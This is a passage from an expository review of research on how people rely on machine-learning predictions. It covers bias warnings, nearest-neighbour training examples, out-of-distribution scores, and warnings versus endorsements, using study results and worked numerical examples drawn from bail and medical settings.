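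Replacing charts with words had an inconsistent effect. In an experiment with 1,326 people, participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when the returns appeared as text and 34.8% of the time when they appeared as bar charts. In another with 410 people and fewer combinations of returns, bar charts did slightly better (42.7% against 41.0%). Gaba and colleagues argue that the results don't conflict, because the smaller experiment covered only part of the range. But this means the advantage of text depends on which returns people see, so replacing charts with text isn't a general remedy.

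An explicit warning had a clearer effect. In a third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, sometimes with the sentence "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of the models:

| Warning | Choices of the fair model |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| Above the biased model | 54.2% |
| Above the fair model | 25.4% |

The warning changed choices by 16 percentage points when it was true and by 13 when it was false. The false warning appeared above a chart showing that the model had paid men and women the same, so participants could have caught the mistake. The warning seems to have worked largely because people believed it, and much less because it helped them understand the numbers.

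That may be good enough if the warning is correct, since a user who distrusts the right predictions because they were told to makes the same decisions as one who worked out why. But this warning was about unequal past returns, not gaps in training data. The fair model also wasn't clearly the right choice, because it earned less on average.

Gaba and colleagues also found that people cared more about bias when it hurt them. When participants invested for themselves and the biased model favoured their own gender, 17% of men and 26% of women chose the fair model. When the biased model disadvantaged them, 50% of men and 69% of women did. These participants could see the returns, so the difference came at least partly from motive. Motive may also have played a part for the Black participants who objected to data that showed Black people as unhappy. A clearer sentence might help people notice a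 skew without making them act on it, particularly if the errors would probably affect someone else.

None of these experiments gave people a sentence explaining how the training data was skewed and how that affected the model's predictions, then recorded which predictions they followed. A test of the system trained on happy White and sad Black faces would need to check whether people overruled it when it labeled a Black person sad but still accepted its answer when it labeled a Black person happy. Before writing the sentence, researchers would also have to try the model on happy Black faces and sad White faces to find out where it errs.

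## Showing training examples close to the case at hand

Showing a judge the past defendants most similar to a 20-year-old defendant reveals any age gap between them while the judge is making the decision. The judge still has to decide whether the matches are close enough and what to conclude if their outcomes differ.

### How an interface finds the nearest examples

The computer first represents each case as a list of numbers. For the court's risk score, these could be age and number of prior arrests. A year and an arrest aren't comparable units, so the computer divides each difference by the attribute's standard deviation, a measure of how much the attribute typically varies. With invented standard deviations of 10 years and 4 arrests, the distance between two defendants is:

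distance = √[(difference in age ÷ 10)² + (difference in arrests ÷ 4)²]

The computer calculates this distance from the new case to every training case, sorts the results, and shows the closest few with their outcomes. Here are five neighbours for each of two defendants:

| Closest to a 30-year-old with 2 arrests | Distance | Came to court? | Closest to a 20-year-old with 12 arrests | Distance | Came to court? |
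|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 29, 2 arrests | 0.10 | Yes | Age 27, 13 arrests | 0.74 | Yes |
| Age 31, 2 arrests | 0.10 | Yes | Age 26, 10 arrests | 0.78 | No |
| Age 32, 2 arrests | 0.20 | Yes | Age 29, 12 arrests | 0.90 | No |
| Age 30, 3 arrests | 0.25 | Yes | Age 30, 11 arrests | 1.03 | No |
| Age 31, 3 arrests | 0.27 | Yes | Age 25, 8 arrests | 1.12 | Yes |

The distances indicate how well the training data cover a case, and the outcomes indicate how ambiguous it is. The training data include people very like the 30-year-old, all of whom came to court. They include nobody very like the 20-year-old, and among the closest people, some came to court and some did not.

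Coverage and ambiguity don't always go together. If the neighbours are close but their outcomes are split, the model had plenty of similar cases to learn from, but the case is hard to predict. Distant neighbours with the same outcome are the most misleading pattern, because their agreement looks like certainty even though the data contain no similar cases.

Five neighbours are also a small sample. If 30% of people like a given defendant miss court, there is still a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five neighbours came to court, and a 34% chance if only three are shown. A user who feels nearly certain whenever all the neighbours shown had the same outcome will trust some predictions too much.

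To find training examples similar to a new image or signal, designers usually compare the numbers a neural network computes internally from each one. Comparing the raw data works less well because two pictures of the same object can differ in almost every pixel. The examples chosen this way are ones the network represents similarly, and a user may not see the resemblance.

### Similar examples and influential examples

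Nearest neighbours resemble a case, but they didn't necessarily affect the prediction. *Training-data attribution* estimates which training examples did. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give the usual definition. Remove one example, train the model again, and compare its error on the case at hand:

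attribution = error without the example − error with the example

A positive score means the example improved the prediction. Retraining a large model once for every example would take far too long, so most research in the field is about faster approximations.

A training example can strongly influence a prediction without resembling the case at hand. In the straight-line risk score from earlier, the average age in the training data is about 37. A surprising outcome for a 54-year-old tilts the whole line. It moves the estimate for a 21-year-old about 2.7 times as far as an equally surprising outcome for a 37-year-old would, and in the opposite direction. So a list of the most influential examples could include people in their fifties, and a judge couldn't tell from it whether the data covered 21-year-olds.

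Training data attribution seems to suit people who build models better than people who use them. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and human resources. None had heard of attribution. Those who only used models were generally not interested in training data, and one who was interested had no time to look into it. Developers thought attribution could help them find faulty records. Nguyen and colleagues describe end-users as open to explanations based on training data, but not as giving them priority.

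In a follow-up survey, 31 people who had built models looked at misclassified cases and chose how many training examples they wanted to inspect. They chose ten, the maximum, 64% of the time, and nobody chose one. The standard definition scores one example at a time, so it doesn't match what these developers wanted.

### Comparing leaves

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, asked 33 employees of a US national laboratory to imagine they were assistant botanists. A model named the species of a leaf, and participants decided whether to follow it. Sometimes they also saw related leaves from the training data, including leaves of other species, arranged in a grid, a tree or a network. The leaves appeared either as greyscale photographs or as rose charts, circular charts of measured features such as elongation.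 Every participant used all three layouts and a version without examples, each in both visual forms. The model was right on 20 of the 27 leaves in each condition.

The main measure, called "appropriate trust", was the share of decisions in which a participant followed a correct recommendation or rejected a wrong one, so it measures reliance rather than trust. All six displays raised appropriate trust and reduced over-reliance. The effects were large. In one comparison, appropriate trust rose by 0.84 standard deviations, and participants with a good display made almost no bad decisions. Photographs also reduced under-reliance, but the effect of rose charts on it was unclear.

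The visual form mattered much more than the layout. Participants relied on the model far more appropriately with photographs than with rose charts. Rose charts in a grid led to both over-reliance and under-reliance. The tree worked better for rose charts, perhaps because its connecting lines made them somewhat easier to read. Participants still rated the grid as the easiest layout to understand, so a designer who used only those ratings would have chosen the less effective layout for rose charts.

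The rose charts showed exactly the features the model used, while the photographs contained details the model never received. If participants had benefited mainly from insight into the model, the rose charts should have helped at least as much as the photographs. More likely, participants compared the leaf with the labelled photographs and identified it themselves. That gave them the independent judgement users need when they doubt a prediction. A judge can't check a prediction in this way by comparing a defendant with past ones.

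Unlike judges, participants learned immediately after every decision whether the model had been right, and this feedback strongly affected their trust. But participants who saw photographs tended to lower their trust rating on wrong recommendations even before they received the feedback, so it wasn't the only influence. All the leaves came from the ten species in the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a leaf from a species that wasn't in it.

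### Variation among heartbeats

Doctors can read electrocardiograms, so they may learn more from neighbouring training examples than a beginner would. Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, using a model that sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into one normal and three irregular kinds. The model was 98.3% accurate overall but only about 70% accurate on the two rarest kinds, which made up 2.7% and 0.8% of the data.

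For each beat, the display retrieved the 50 nearest training beats. It showed a bar chart of their labels, a row of dots in order of similarity, and an overlaid plot of the beats. The plot looks almost like a single line when the neighbours are alike and noisy when they differ.

Eleven physicians and three medical students classified 12 beats with this display and 12 with a baseline. The baseline showed the predicted kind of beat and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the beat that most influenced the prediction. They classified another 12 with the neighbours and a tool for altering the beat to see how the output changed. The model was wrong about four beats in each set of 12.

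| Predictions that participants accepted | Probability and highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With the baseline, participants accepted wrong predictions somewhat more often than correct ones. Their comments help explain this, because seven of the fourteen leaned towards the right answer and then reasoned their way to the wrong one. One started to say that a beat wasn't normal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and found reasons to agree.

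All participants said they gave the prediction less weight when the neighbours' overlaid beats varied a lot. But they didn't treat all variation as a bad sign. One participant expected to see some ventricular beats (one of the other irregular kinds) among the neighbours of a "fusion" beat, which combines a normal beat with a ventricular one. In another case, most neighbours were normal, but a participant noticed that the normal ones had a small wave that the patient's beat lacked, and correctly sided with the minority. A probability of 60% would have shown that the prediction was uncertain, but not the reason for the uncertainty.

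The sample is too small to estimate the benefit precisely. Fourteen people each judged four wrong predictions with each display, giving 56 judgments per display. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 25-point drop in accepted errors has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 45 points. The six-point rise in accepted correct predictions could easily be due to chance. The participants came from the researchers' own networks and had to think aloud, which may have made them more careful than usual. When they didn't accept a wrong prediction, they often wanted more information about the patient and hadn't settled on another answer. The display therefore seems to have made them appropriately hesitant, but it didn't necessarily lead them to the correct diagnosis.

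Participants also had trouble when the neighbours looked nothing like the beat they were judging. Suresh and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few beats of the rarer kinds. This didn't occur to the participants, although they understood it when the researchers explained it afterwards. They could use neighbours to judge whether a beat was ambiguous, but didn't use them to judge how well the data covered beats like it. A sentence about how rare irregular beats were in the data might have helped, and Suresh and colleagues recommend telling users about the data distribution for this reason.

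### When the nearest example isn't near

A search for nearest neighbours always finds some, even when none are close. If a clerk entered a defendant's age as 200, the search would still return five past defendants. They would take up as much of the screen as five near-identical matches, and a hurried user might be reassured simply because the system had found precedents. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end-users, participants found similar examples intuitive, and one said that they increased trust "on an emotional level".

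Some displays add to the problem by showing only examples from the category the model predicted. Suppose a model mistakes a badly written 4 for a 6. The display will show the odd 6s in the training data that look most like this 4, so the mistake will seem reasonable.

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) tested a remedy for this. They asked 98 English speakers to judge a model's readings of digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. One group saw the three closest examples from the predicted category, and the other saw three typical examples from it, which were less like the digit in question.

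| | Closest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of right predictions (1–5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Rated correctness of wrong predictions (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Predictions judged correctly | 65% | 70% |

Typical examples made people more doubtful of wrong predictions without making them more doubtful of right ones. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement. Every group saw examples, so the closest examples may still have been better than none.

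Another remedy is to add examples from other likely categories. *PCNN* (2023) tested this on images of easily confused categories, such as species of tern. In a study with 60 people, the extra examples reduced over-reliance and raised the share of correct decisions to accept or reject a prediction by almost ten percentage points.

Neither remedy tells a user when every example is far from the case at hand. Showing the distances could, but a judge would not know what a figure like 0.74 means. Suresh and colleagues decided against showing distances for this reason, and also because dots for similar heartbeats would have overlapped. Their users saw the order of the neighbours but not how far away they were. The network layout in Yang and colleagues' experiment also did not reflect distances, to leave room for the pictures.

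A display could instead compare the distance with what is usual. If 99% of past defendants have a match within 0.3, it could show that the closest match for this 20-year-old is more than twice that far away. An automatic flag would apply a cut-off to the same number. For attributes that users understand, it may be better to describe the difference. A judge who reads "Every match is at least five years older" learns how the neighbours differ from the defendant, not just that they do.

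Distances can also be wrong. The network that can only tell cats from dogs may place an airplane close to the cats, and a display that gave only the distance would then be falsely reassuring. Anyone who saw the pictures side by side would notice the problem at once. Users have no such check for defendants, since two people can match on all seven recorded attributes and still differ in something that nobody recorded.

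Neighbours can also influence a user's own judgement of a case. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked people to predict whether an image classifier would label pictures correctly. People did better when they saw each picture's nearest neighbours, and the improvement seemed related to how similar those neighbours were. But the neighbours also seemed to change how participants themselves classified the pictures. If a model groups a case with the wrong neighbours, a user who adopts that grouping is less able to correct the model.

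### A map of the model's uncertainty

Distance is easier to understand when it is shown on a map. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) tested a method called Unsupervised DeepView, which draws a data set as points in two dimensions. It marks the points where a model has low confidence in its answer or where someone could easily fool it by altering the image. The background colour estimates how certain the model would be on unseen cases, and white areas have no data to support an estimate. In principle, users can see gaps in the data, although flattening images into two dimensions distorts some of the distances.

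Of the 196 participants, 100 saw maps for two models that recognised handwritten digits. Both models had the same stated accuracy, but one had far fewer uncertain points, and these were badly written digits. The other model's uncertain points included some clearly written digits. Participants rated each model for qualities such as trustworthiness and reliability on a six-point scale, where lower scores are better. The more certain model scored 2.91 and the less certain one 3.51, a moderate and statistically significant difference.

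Newen and colleagues conclude that the map supports some form of trust calibration. But the researchers had told participants that a darker map meant a more certain model, so the ratings may show little more than that people understood the key. Calibrated trust has to match reliability, and a model that is uncertain more often isn't necessarily less reliable. Take two hypothetical models that each make 100 predictions:

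| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 90 | 90 |
| Predictions marked uncertain | 20 | 5 |
| Errors among those marked uncertain | 9 | 1 |
| Errors among the rest | 1 of 80 | 9 of 95 |

Model A is more useful than Model B, even though B's map looks more reassuring, because nearly all of A's errors are in places where the map gives users a reason to be careful. Preferring B because it has fewer uncertain points would be a mistake. In the experiment, the model with fewer uncertain points also had the more sensible ones, so participants would have preferred it whichever way they reasoned. When asked what had decided their ratings, 29 named the example images and 36 named the number of points, and those 36 might well have chosen Model B.

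The maps had no clear advantage over accuracy percentages either. Participants who saw only the percentages were about as satisfied with their explanation as those who saw maps, and trusted it about as much. Participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the study measured trust in whole models rather than reliance on predictions.

### Reliance on loan predictions

Users can compare leaves, heartbeats and digits as pictures or curves. Banks and courts mostly work with tables of attributes, which are harder to compare at a glance. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) measured reliance on a model that uses this kind of data. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications after eight practice rounds. Participants worked with no model, with a model's prediction and confidence, or with these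 and one of four kinds of explanation. One kind showed the three nearest applicants in the training data and highlighted the attributes that differed from the current applicant's. The model was right on five of the eight applications.

Cau and Spano credit the gain in accuracy to counterfactual explanations, not nearest neighbours. A counterfactual explanation shows altered versions of the application that would have received the opposite prediction. Participants who saw these relied on the model more when it was right. A high confidence score also increased reliance.

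The display may have limited what people could learn from the neighbours, because it showed the model's prediction for each of them, not the actual decision on record. Three similar applicants marked "accept" show that the model treats similar people alike, which would also be true if it were wrong about all of them. In the court example, the model might predict that all five of the 20-year-old's neighbours would miss court, and a display of those predictions would hide that two of them came. Cau and Spano also describe an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues (2023), in which people followed confident but wrong advice more often when they saw examples than when they saw explanations based on features or rules.

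## Unfamiliar cases, without and with a warning

Users who are shown similar training examples must judge for themselves whether a match is close enough. A computer can make that comparison instead and display a warning when a case is unlike the training data. The warning may add little if people already follow the model less on unfamiliar cases without one, but it could prevent many mistakes if they follow the model more on those cases.

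### Young defendants and short biographies

The bail experiment by Liu and colleagues was one of three with the same design. In the second, participants predicted whether defendants from ProPublica's well-known dataset of 7,214 people would reoffend within two years. The model was trained only on defendants aged 26 and over. In the third, participants guessed from an online biography whether someone was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor, and the model was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters. About 1,300 people took part in each experiment, and each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

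Liu and colleagues looked for gaps in the training data that reduced accuracy. They tried splitting the bail records by gender but dropped that split because the model was only one percentage point less accurate on the gender missing from its training data. A warning about that gap would have been true but almost useless to users. With the splits they chose, accuracy fell by about ten points in the two court tasks and seven in the biography task.

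The table compares the model with unaided participants on the same cases. This sample differs slightly from the full pool of cases, so the drops also differ slightly from those for the full pool.

| Task | Cases | People alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 25 and over (familiar) | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Bail | Under 25 (unfamiliar) | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 26 and over (familiar) | 60.0% | 65.5% |
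| Reoffending | Under 26 (unfamiliar) | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | Longer biographies (familiar) | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| Profession | Shorter biographies (unfamiliar) | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In the court tasks, the researchers balanced the outcomes, so a coin toss would be right half the time. The models did little better than that on young defendants. But people also did worse on these defendants, so participants who rejected a prediction had little basis for making a better one.

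In the bail task, participants' answers matched the model's about ten points less often for young defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that people recognise when predictions are more likely to be wrong. If so, people adjust their reliance without any disclosure.

However, three of the six groups in each experiment never saw the model's predictions for the 20 cases, so their answers could match the model's only by coincidence. In the bail task, these groups also matched the model less often for young defendants. In the reoffending task, the drop was statistically significant in all three groups that saw no predictions, but in only one of the three that did. Distrust of the model therefore probably doesn't explain most of the drop. A participant who thinks 19-year-olds are unreliable will often disagree with a model trained only on older people, whether or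 not they see its prediction.

When judging young defendants in the bail task, participants who saw the model's predictions gave answers that matched its wrong predictions more often than participants in two of the three groups that saw none. Seeing the predictions made people more likely to repeat the model's errors, even though the model was about as accurate as guessing.

Participants also did no better than the model alone. Every group was less accurate than the model on familiar cases, and although some groups were slightly more accurate on unfamiliar court cases, none was significantly so.

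The biography task showed the opposite pattern. Participants agreed with the model slightly more often on short biographies, but the difference was less than four points and significant in only one group. They also accepted more of its correct answers on short biographies. Liu and colleagues suggest that people feel confident enough to overrule the model when they have a long text to read, and turn to the model for help when a short text leaves them unsure. This may partly explain the pattern, but people working without the model were also right more often on short biographies (68.4% against 63.5%), which by itself would make them agree more often with correct predictions.

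Some participants could change a defendant's details, including age, and see whether the prediction changed. In the bail task, people who had used this tool were more likely to name age, the attribute that defined the gap, as an important factor in their decisions. Those who had it throughout also found the assistance more useful. But they did not follow fewer wrong predictions than people with ordinary explanations.

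None of the three experiments tested disclosure, although a later survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), lists them as research on "telling users the data distribution". Liu and colleagues describe six groups that differed only in the explanations and predictions they received, and mention no message about which cases were unfamiliar. The results are therefore evidence of what people do without a warning.

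### Relying more on the model where it is weaker

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) also studied how people rely on models under covariate shift. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that the study found people relied on the model more on unfamiliar data, where it was less accurate, and they call this surprising.

People might follow a model more often on unfamiliar cases because those cases are also difficult for people. Suppose someone follows the model whenever they feel unsure, which happens on 30% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. They will follow it twice as often on the unfamiliar cases without thinking about the training data.

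This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model may still be more accurate than the person. In the biography task, the model's accuracy fell by more than seven points on short biographies but was still eight points higher than that of people working alone. A warning that made participants rely on themselves more would probably have led to worse answers.

Unfamiliar cases can therefore increase reliance on the model, by making people less sure of their own answers, or reduce it, by exposing errors that people can recognise. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task and on what the user knows, so neither Liu and colleagues' court results nor Chiang and Yin's result should be taken as the general rule.

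Users who rarely learn whether a model was right may judge it by how often it agrees with them (Lu and Yin, 2021, *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*). This works only if their own answers are good. For example, if a judge and a risk score both underestimate how often young defendants miss court, the two will usually agree, and the judge will see no reason to doubt the score.

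Teaching users about machine learning in general is one possible remedy. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied lessons for people without a technical background. Such a lesson can explain that models tend to be less accurate on cases unlike their training data, but users must still recognise those cases themselves unless a warning flags them.

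### How a computer measures unfamiliarity

The simplest method is to check whether each attribute lies within the range found in the training data. If the youngest defendant in the data was 25, the computer flags everyone younger. But this check misses unusual combinations of values that are each within range, such as a 25-year-old with twelve arrests.

The distance to the nearest training cases can reveal such a gap, but the computer has to search the data for every new case. A cheaper method summarises the data by its averages and by how the attributes vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* then measures how far a case is from the average, given that variation:

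d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of the case's attributes and μ is the list of averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each attribute varies and how closely each pair of attributes moves together. For two attributes, the formula becomes:

d² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − r²)

The z values are the case's distances from the two averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the attributes.

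Suppose the average defendant is 37 with 5 prior arrests, the standard deviations are 10 years and 4 arrests, and the correlation is 0.6 because arrests accumulate with age. These two defendants are equally far from the average on each attribute taken separately:

| Defendant | Age (z₁) | Arrests (z₂) | Distance if r were 0 | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 54, 12 arrests | +1.7 | +1.75 | 2.44 | 1.93 |
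| Age 20, 12 arrests | −1.7 | +1.75 | 2.44 | 3.86 |

Accounting for the correlation lowers the distance for the older defendant, who fits the usual pattern, and raises it for the younger one, who goes against it. If both attributes follow bell curves, 95% of cases lie within a distance of about 2.45. A computer using that cut-off would flag the 20-year-old and pass the 54-year-old, but it would pass both if it ignored the correlation.

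*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* applies this method to neural networks that diagnose skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. At each layer of the network, the computer summarises each category's training examples separately, then measures how far the new case is from the closest category.

The method assumes that the data form a single cloud, or one cloud per category, with most cases near the centre. If a data set includes people aged 18 to 25 and 55 to 65 but nobody in between, the method will treat a 40-year-old as familiar because 40 is close to the average age. A search for the nearest training cases would reveal the gap, because the closest would be 15 years away.

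### Choosing a cut-off

Any of these distances can serve as a warning once someone chooses a cut-off above which the computer flags a case. A low cut-off flags many familiar cases by mistake, and a high one misses unfamiliar cases. A common choice is a cut-off that 95% of familiar cases pass, which wrongly flags the other 5% however good the method is.

The health study used this cut-off to compare the Mahalanobis method with one based on Gram matrices, which record how features inside the network occur together. It tested both on data from different sources and on inputs that had nothing to do with the disease:

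| Model (accuracy on familiar data) | Unfamiliar data | Model's accuracy | Flagged by Mahalanobis | Flagged by Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (92%) | Lesions from another collection | 74% | 10% | 26% |
| Skin lesions (92%) | Photographs of faces | No correct answer | 100% | 95% |
| Lung sounds (79%) | Recordings from another stethoscope | 2% | 46% | 42% |
| Lung sounds (79%) | Sounds from YouTube videos | Not measured | 98% | 97% |
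| Parkinson's (82%) | Healthy people imitating the symptoms | 27% | 98% | 99% |

The methods detected faces almost perfectly, but a person can see without a warning that a face isn't a close-up of a mole. They did much worse on lesions from another collection, which might look ordinary to a user. The model was 18 points less accurate on these lesions, yet the Mahalanobis method failed to flag 90% of them. Both methods also missed more than half of the stethoscope recordings, which the model almost always got wrong. For these models, the warnings were least reliable on some of the inputs that users would find hardest to recognise as unfamiliar.

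Suppose a skin clinic receives 900 images like the training data and 100 like those in the other collection. The Mahalanobis method would flag 45 of the familiar images and 10 of the unfamiliar ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (900) | 45 | 855 |
| Unfamiliar (100) | 10 | 90 |

Fewer than one in five warnings would be about an unfamiliar image, and false alarms can make people slower to respond to real ones. Missing the other 90 images could also cause harm if doctors assumed that an image without a warning was familiar.

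### A familiarity score on the screen

The health study gave users a score from 0 to 100, calculated from these distances, instead of a warning. The researchers scaled it so that 95% of familiar examples scored at least 90.

The name "confidence score" invites a misunderstanding. Someone who sees a score of 85 might think the diagnosis has an 85% chance of being right, when the score means that the input lies outside the range that contains 95% of familiar examples. A score of 96 can also appear next to a familiar but ambiguous mole, for which the model's diagnosis is little better than a guess.

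To test the score, the researchers asked 192 people recruited online to imagine using three health apps. Each participant saw 24 results, half of them with a score, and rated how much they trusted each result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it. High scores raised trust and low scores lowered it. The table shows the size of these effects as a coefficient r, where about 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large:

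| Effect of showing the score on | Familiar inputs (high score) | Unfamiliar inputs (low score) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the result | 0.475 | 0.317 |
| Willingness to make a medical decision | 0.200 | 0.158 |

The score affected what people said they would do at most about half as much as it affected their trust. Neither measure is strictly reliance, because the situations were imaginary and participants knew the data weren't their own. The study also didn't count how many correct and incorrect diagnoses participants accepted.

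Participants also saw or heard each input, so some might have spotted an unsuitable photograph without the score, but they could only guess whether the app could handle it. The researchers note that assigning scores at random would have helped to measure the score's own effect.

After each type of data, participants looked at five new inputs and picked the ones they expected to score highly. The researchers compared their choices with the correct set by dividing the number of inputs in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for audio and 0.64 for charts of movement, where 1 is a perfect match. People had apparently learned something about which inputs suited the model. This could help them without their having to judge the diagnosis, because someone who sees a low score can take a better photograph, whereas a judge who sees one can't change the defendant's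 age.

### One adjustment for every case

Many predictions are numbers, such as next month's sales, which a user can adjust instead of accepting or rejecting outright. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, studies how people adjust predictions for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, which it calls inliers and outliers. In its framework, the user corrects for the model's bias, its tendency to predict too high or too low. Since the model may be further off on outliers, the ideal adjustment is larger for them.

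DiSorbo and colleagues expected people to make adjustments that were too similar for inliers and outliers, which they call *naïve adjusting*. In an online experiment, participants who faced a mixture of the two were on average 143% to 176% further from the best possible predictions than participants who faced only inliers or only outliers.

People in the comparison group who saw only outliers came much closer to the right adjustment, so participants evidently could make large adjustments when needed. Those who saw a mixture had more trouble varying the adjustment from case to case.

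The straight-line risk score from the beginning shows how a sensible user could fall into this. It was exactly right for the older age groups and 12 percentage points too low for defendants under 25. Suppose a judge sees 80 older defendants and 20 young ones, and works out from experience that the score is too low by 2.4 points on average (20% of 12). The judge then adds 2.4 points to every estimate:

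| Defendants | Ideal adjustment | Judge's adjustment | Error per case | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 aged 25 and over | 0 | +2.4 | 2.4 | 192 |
| 20 under 25 | +12 | +2.4 | 9.6 | 192 |

The judge's estimates are now correct on average even though each one is wrong, which is a numerical example of overall calibration without case-level calibration.

*When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) found that people also respond too uniformly to information about uncertainty. Participants saw a model's predictive distribution, which shows the probability the model assigns to each possible value. Seeing it brought their answers closer to the model's predictions whether the distribution was narrow or wide. Ideally, a wide distribution would leave people freer to disagree, because it means the prediction is more uncertain. The effect may depend on how much people know about machine learning and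 about the subject.

### Marking the familiar cases as well

In a second experiment, DiSorbo and colleagues told some participants when a case's attributes made it an outlier (a warning) and others when they made it an inlier (an endorsement). Both messages helped people vary their adjustments. The average distance from the optimal prediction fell as follows:

| Message | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Warning on outliers | 35% |
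| Endorsement on inliers | 28% |
| Both | 49% |

It may seem odd that marking the ordinary cases helped almost as much as marking the unusual ones. But the judge in the example makes exactly half of the total error on familiar cases. The error on each is small, but there are four times as many of them. This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. If a share p of cases is unfamiliar and each needs an adjustment of b, a judge who is right on average adds pb to every case. The errors per 100 cases are then:

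Unfamiliar: 100p × (b − pb) = 100bp(1 − p)

Familiar: 100(1 − p) × pb = 100bp(1 − p)

If users responded perfectly, warnings would remove the first error and endorsements would remove the second. Real users don't, and the split between the two errors will differ for a user whose single adjustment is too high or too low on average. Still, the calculation shows why warnings alone can leave much of the problem unsolved.

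Participants did better with both warnings and endorsements than with warnings alone. In principle, endorsements add nothing if a system flags every outlier, because every case without a warning is then an inlier. It seems participants didn't fully make this inference. The health study supports this interpretation, since its scores affected trust more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones.

Together, the messages cut the error by about half, although the comparison groups in the first experiment suggest that people could do better still. If a mixture makes the error 2.43 to 2.76 times as large as with only one kind of case, halving it still leaves it about 1.2 to 1.4 times as large. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments.

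DiSorbo and colleagues also studied "fringeliers", their term for cases with attributes only slightly outside the range of the training data. For a model trained on defendants aged 25 and over, a 24-year-old would be one. The model might be almost as accurate for that person as for a 25-year-old, so a warning could do harm if it led a judge to make the same large adjustment as for an 18-year-old. In a third experiment, warnings and endorsements still helped when such cases were present.

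Of the research on warnings described here, these experiments come closest to showing that disclosure about a single case improves how people use a prediction. They measured how close people's predictions came to the best possible answer, not what they thought of the model. But a court would find it hard to match the conditions, because the judge would need some idea of how far the score was off for young defendants, and a warning that a case is unfamiliar doesn't provide that. The results also concern numerical adjustments, and a small improvement in an estimate may not change a yes-or-no decision about bail.

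Unlike warnings, endorsements risk making people more likely to accept wrong predictions. Familiar cases can still be hard to predict, and the bail model was wrong about nearly a third of them. Participants in that experiment already agreed with its wrong predictions about older defendants at least as often as with its correct ones. A message such as "this is a typical case" would be accurate, but judges could easily read it as a guarantee that the prediction is right, and they might then catch even fewer of these errors. Endorsements make the most sense for kinds of cases the model has predicted reliably.

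Lai and colleagues tested a way for users to find such cases themselves. They asked 240 people to act as moderators of online comments and choose keywords for which a model could be trusted to detect abuse. The model would then report only comments that contained one of those keywords and that it classified as toxic. This resembles an endorsement, but people decide where to trust the model before it goes into use, by inspecting its behaviour on their own community's comments.

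The rules raised precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic, above what the model achieved alone, whichever data it had learned from. The combination also beat keyword rules without a model, but only when the model had learned from the same community's comments. With a model trained on different data, the moderators would have done better using keyword rules alone, and they could not have learned this from messages about individual comments.

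## Data disclosure compared with saying where the model errs

A warning that a case is unfamiliar leaves the user to guess how often the model is wrong on such cases. If the designer has measured the error rate, it may be simpler to tell the user that. A judge who knows that the risk score is right for 67% of defendants under 25 can use that figure to decide how much to doubt the score for the next such defendant. Learning that the training data include nobody that young would explain the figure but add little to that decision.

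This holds only if the figure is right for the case at hand. Designers can describe reliability in several ways, and each fails in different circumstances.

### Scores, regions and general limits

| Type of statement | Example for the court's risk score | Varies between cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "90% confident that this defendant will come to court" | Yes |
| Region of frequent error | "One in three predictions is wrong for defendants under 25" | Yes, between regions |
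| General statement of limits | "Small mistakes in the records can change the prediction" | No |

A *confidence score* is usually the probability that the model assigns to its prediction. The model produces one for every case with almost no extra computation. Researchers call the scores calibrated if, for example, predictions with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, but the result of such a check applies only to cases like those tested.

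A *region of frequent error* is a group of cases that users can recognise and in which the model is wrong unusually often. Someone has to find the region and count the errors in it. A *general statement of limits* is the easiest to write, but it is the same for every prediction, so it helps users decide which predictions to trust only if they can tell which cases the limits affect.

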